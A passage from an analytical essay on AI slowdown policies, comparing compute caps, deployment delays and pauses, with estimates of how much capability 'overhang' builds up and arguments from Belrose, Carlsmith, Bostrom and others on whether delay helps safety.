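A simple bound gives a similar figure. In Larsen and Dean's example allocation, a company with no cap spends 66% of its compute on capabilities. A 15% cap cuts that by a factor of 4.4, but the 15% grows with the company's total compute. If that total quadruples every year, as OpenAI's recently did, the company always has as much research compute as it would have had about 13 months earlier without the cap. It also keeps its staff and the algorithms it has already found. It therefore cannot fall more than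 about 13 months behind its unrestricted path, however long the cap lasts, unless its total compute starts to grow more slowly.

If compute only triples every year, the bound is 16 months. For the 5% that the August proposal leaves, the bound is about 22 months if compute quadruples every year. A fixed percentage cap therefore slows research sharply at first, but the growth rate later recovers. To keep progress slow for longer, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the supply of chips.

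Larsen and Dean do not expect a year to be enough. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's proposed international agreement.

Greenblatt's formula suggests that a 4.4-fold cut in research compute under the cap would at first roughly halve the speed of software progress, if the amount of labor stayed the same. But the cap also covers the chips that run AI assistants, so it could reduce labor too. If AI did all the labor and its contribution also fell 4.4-fold, progress would be 4.4 times slower.

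Tadepalli offers another reason to expect a cap to work. He argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would also have bought more compute to test their ideas. When he accounts for those extra chips, AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration falls from METR's estimate of about 80% to less than half. If he is right, better AI assistants alone could not have produced most of the speedup, and withholding the chips would have prevented much of it.

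### Moving the chips back

Most of the chips freed by a cap would go to customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration with capabilities held to 20%, the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while the shares for safety research and for classifiers that detect misuse rise by less. The chips stay in the same data centers, so the company could move some of them back to research almost immediately and the rest over the following months.

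If effective compute grows 18x a year, a company that is one year behind has 1/18 of the effective compute it would have had. When a 15% cap ends, the returning chips make up a factor of 4.4. Researchers have to make up the remaining factor of about 4 by finding better algorithms. Measured in orders of magnitude, the cap has stored about half of the year's progress and prevented the other half. Delaying all new training runs for a year while research continued normally would store nearly all of the year's progress.

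Moving the chips back would cut customers' share of the company's compute from 51% to 19%. The company would have to withdraw more than 60% of its service, break contracts and lose revenue. This might deter it in normal competition, but probably not if it thought a rival was about to build superintelligence. While the cap lasted, the extra revenue from customers would help it buy more chips, so research could later resume on a larger scale than before. Raising the cap a few percentage points at a time would spread out the release.

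A cap also does not stop research that auditors miss. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish their compute use every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies classify as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check these reports. The two concede that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to mislabel work or do it on outside computers. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all of a company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%.

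elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, and a lag matters more later, when AI does more of the work. A sudden end to both would give researchers a better assistant and 4.4 times the compute together, so it would be safer to lift them one at a time.

The table compares the main proposals. The delays are the estimates given above, and they assume that companies comply.

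| Proposal | What it slows | What still accumulates | How fast a company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research, by about 2–4 weeks in total | Chips, and two weeks of better AI help | At once |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Research, by about 2–5 months in total | Chips, and two to three months of better AI help | At once |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Research, by 2–3 days | Chips and nearly six weeks of better training methods | One training run |
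| Blocking models until they meet safety requirements | Mainly the blocked model | Chips and algorithms, until approval | One training run |
| Only nine-month-old models may do AI research | Research, more as AI does more of it | Chips, and nine months of better AI help | At once |
| 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | Capability research, by at most about 22 months | Chips serving customers, and useful published methods | Days to months |
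| 15% cap on capability research | Capability research, by about a year | Chips serving customers | Days to months |

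## Is a delayed, faster rise more dangerous than an earlier, steadier one?

Some unused progress would build up under all of these limits, so AI would probably advance faster than usual for a while after they ended. Critics who raise this may mean that the limit does more harm than good, or only that it does less good than its supporters expect. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates these claims because people who raise overhang often don't make clear which one they mean.

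The weaker claim, that faster progress after a pause reduces the pause's benefit, is easy to support. Suppose a pause gives safety researchers two extra years with today's models, and AI then makes the next two years' worth of progress in six months. The researchers gain two years with today's models but lose a year and a half with stronger ones. The pause still helps them, but less than it would if progress had resumed at its normal pace.

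The stronger claim needs two premises. The first is that most progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, comes from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that AI progress rebounds so quickly after a pause that researchers know less at each capability level than they would have without the pause. The essay sets the first premise aside and disputes the second. It also starts from a general suspicion of arguments that a side effect outweighs the main effect, though it accepts that this sometimes happens.

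The case for smooth progress also depends on where the danger begins. The essay compares two hypothetical paths. In the smooth one, AI gains one point of capability per step for ten steps. In the other, a cap holds AI at zero for nine steps, and it gains all ten points in the last. If models become dangerous at ten points, researchers get far more time with strong models on the smooth path. If models become dangerous at two points, the smooth path reaches that level after two steps, and the cap would have delayed it by about seven more.

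### Why a fast rise could be worse

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued for both premises. Alignment researchers try a method, see how the model misbehaves and correct it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She also doubted researchers could improve alignment much without also improving capabilities, since the same methods often advance both.

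A sudden rise would leave too little time for correction. Developers can use well-tested older models to help align a new one that is only slightly stronger, but after a large jump, the new model may be far more capable than anything they could use to check it. Belrose attributed almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden rises.

Her evidence about weaker models came from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and she thought their mostly theoretical work had achieved very little. Her evidence is a fair warning about a pause that leaves researchers with nothing useful to study, but in a pause starting now they would have models far stronger than GPT-4. They could learn a lot from those, though perhaps not about problems that appear only in stronger models.

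Her estimate of the jump was small by current standards. She expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause. Effective compute now grows by more than that in a year. Her worry about a fast rise therefore depends mostly on growth in spending and algorithms, which her calculation left out.

AI Impacts gave another reason to prefer a steady rise. Time is probably most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models and a clearer idea of what a dangerous one looks like. Political opportunities may also open up then. Safety researchers could get much of this benefit from unreleased models if companies shared them. The rest of society mostly needs to live with a technology to adapt to it, although a frightening demonstration might prompt some of that adaptation.

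Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself in 2026, shares the concern that civilization won't have adapted to the stored-up progress, but he worries more that an international limit would concentrate power. He still supports serious efforts to restrain AI when safety requires it. He prefers limits that continue to apply at each new level of capability over a single long pause followed by an unchanged race. Developers would move up only after meeting that level's safety standard.

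### What else builds up during a delay

Preparations can accumulate under a limit, just as chips and algorithms can. Researchers can keep testing existing models, governments can set up inspections, and companies can repair the software that a stronger AI might attack. The world may therefore be better prepared for a jump that starts two years later. Carlsmith adds that people could use some of the time to strengthen the limit itself, which would make a sudden end less likely.

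How much safety research gets done under a ceiling depends on how capable the permitted models are. Carlsmith puts most of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A ceiling set just below the capability needed for that work would waste much of the delay, while one set just above it could allow a great deal of research, provided the models were safe enough to use and there were enough chips to run them.

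Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make humans smarter so that they can solve alignment. This wouldn't require frontier models, so Belrose's objection mostly doesn't apply. But Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains and then having the enhanced people do the research would take more than a decade. Ten years of progress at recent rates would create an overhang of more than 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Progress would probably slow long before then, but the plan still needs limits on chips and research as well as on training.

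A pause might also change what kind of AI comes next. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* thought language models were a relatively safe route to AGI, since people can read much of their reasoning and give them instructions. A pause on training larger language models might push researchers toward designs that are harder to align. But it might also lead researchers to build better systems around existing models, which the commenter considered the most promising option for alignment. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

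### Two years of steady progress or a two-year wait

AI Impacts asks how much better it would be to get two years' worth of progress over two years than to get none for two years and then all of it at once. To compare these, suppose AI becomes dangerous at the level it would reach after two years of ordinary progress. Let a year of safety research during those two years be worth 1 on average, and a year of safety research with today's models be worth *v*.

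Steady progress then gives researchers 2 units of work before AI becomes dangerous. If development stops for two years and AI then takes *R* years to reach the same level, they get 2*v* + *R*. The pause leaves them behind if

*v* < 1 − *R*/2.

| Path | Work done if *v* is 0.5 | Work done if *v* is 0.9 | Value of *v* at which the pause breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of steady progress | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
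| Pause, then a 3-month rise | 1.25 | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| Pause, then an 8-month rise | 1.67 | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| Pause, then a 1-year rise | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Pause, then a 2-year rise (resume model) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0 |

The weaker claim about overhang holds in every row where the rise takes less than two years, but the stronger claim also requires that today's models be much less useful for safety research than the next ones would be.

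*Against "argument from overhang risk"* reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. It argues that an overhang takes much time away from researchers only if developers use it up within months, or perhaps a year, and expresses doubt that they could. That doubt seems less justified for a short ceiling in 2026. If developers kept their chips in use and released two years of stored progress over six months to a year, AI would reach the dangerous level in about five to eight months. For the pause to break even, today's models would then have to be worth between two-thirds and four-fifths as much as their successors.

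The result also changes if AI becomes dangerous later. Under the catch-up model, a pause does not delay any capability level that AI reaches after catching up. If AI would become dangerous only after ten years of ordinary progress, a two-year pause now would not delay the danger, but researchers would spend two of the ten years with older models. The essay makes the related point that an *n*-year pause is less useful the less likely superintelligence is within *n* years.

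Someone who thinks a pause is harmful has to believe that safety work depends heavily on models that do not exist yet, and that AI would catch up fast afterward. Someone who favors a pause can deny either claim. They may also think the danger is close, in which case even fairly unproductive extra years could matter. Nobody has measured *v*. OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to believe it, wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. This suggests *v* is below 1 but doesn't show how far below.

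The calculation leaves out any harm from speed itself. A government that needs a year to pass a law cannot do so during a three-month rise, however much its safety researchers have learned. Some experiments on the new models also have to be run one after another, so two years of preparation cannot fully replace time spent with those models.

### Would building AGI sooner help?

If delay adds to an overhang, developing AI sooner may reduce it. OpenAI used this idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to argue for reaching AGI early. It wanted a slow takeoff, meaning a slow transition from the first AGI to its successors, because this "gives us more time to figure out empirically" how to make AI safe.

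*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument that a slow takeoff is safer, and that it is more likely if AGI arrives soon because the compute overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later. But longer timelines might bring even larger safety gains, so the argument also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time before it. Suppose that hurrying brings AGI two years closer and makes the takeoff last one year longer. That is a good trade only if a year during takeoff is worth more than two years beforehand.

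The same post names several things that could suddenly increase the supply of compute, including a moratorium on large training runs, a new computing technology and a surge of investment. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* found this hard to reconcile with his argument a year earlier, which gave the overhang as a reason to hurry, because a huge expansion of the chip supply would enlarge that overhang. Even 1% of that money would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

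Altman told critics of the plan that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). His reply did not address the overhang, and OpenAI's ambitions kept growing. In January 2025, Altman joined President Trump to promote Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*). By August, he was predicting that the company would spend trillions (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

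OpenAI has a partial defense, since chips it uses at once do not sit idle and a larger supply may itself bring AGI sooner. But if final training runs still took only a small share of OpenAI's chips when it trained the first AGI, the company would have plenty left to run copies of it. Reaching AGI early would therefore not by itself produce the slow takeoff predicted in the argument.

### Bostrom on when to wait

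In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with a safe one. Launching at once then gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

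A choice of dates is harder, because waiting makes the launch safer while people go on dying. If the launch happens after *t* years, the number of years a person can expect to live is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁.

Bostrom's model assumes that a person's yearly risk of death is 1/40 before superintelligence is launched and 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If launching immediately would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work cuts that chance by a fifth, the best delay is about seven years. When Bostrom adds other considerations, such as people caring less about the distant future, most of the best delays are still no more than a few years.

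The formula has no term for overhang. Bostrom includes it in a list of 14 ways a pause could backfire, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Stored chips and algorithms might cause explosive progress when the pause ended, and the world would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a dangerous model. The list also includes a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban, the danger Barnett raised in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*.

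We can still use his formula to estimate how much risk an overhang would have to add to make waiting no better than launching immediately. In the example above, a two-year wait lowers the risk from 50% to 32%, and an overhang would have to raise it back to about 48%. But if researchers confined to old models could cut the risk by only 2% of its current value each year, a two-year wait would be slightly worse than no wait even without an overhang. Belrose's doubts about safety research during a pause therefore matter at least as much here as her fear of a sudden jump in capabilities.

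Bostrom prefers a late pause, after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it fully. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects the pause to bring a "safety windfall", because researchers could finally test the actual system and use it in their research. Safety would improve very quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, it is worth reaching AGI sooner to get to this period.

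At recent rates of progress, a six-month pause would build up an overhang of only about 4x in effective compute. If AI had doubled the speed of research by the time the pause began, and that research continued, the overhang would be 18x. A late pause, though short, would thus come when unused progress may build up fastest. It might also be hard to arrange. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead on such a pause, but notes that these leads are only a few months long.

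Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% yearly risk of death is too high and uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these numbers, delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years if the limit worked well. An overhang would change his conclusion only if it cancelled nearly all of the safety gain.

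In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. Bostrom counts only people alive today, although his earlier work helped make future generations' interests central to the study of existential risk. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

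In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom conceded that he had set aside the question of which date would minimize existential risk. A critic in the discussion predicted that people would still quote the paper as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's point of view as the correct one, but thought it could be part of a more complex ethical position.

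Another reader rejected his point about overhang, arguing that a pause followed by an explosive jump would be a failed pause. A successful one, in this reader's view, would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was a consensus that continuing was safe. People would keep using the AI systems they already had, so they could still adapt to them. This is a good answer for a pause as broad as the one MIRI proposes, if the pause holds, but not for a cap that covers only the largest training runs.
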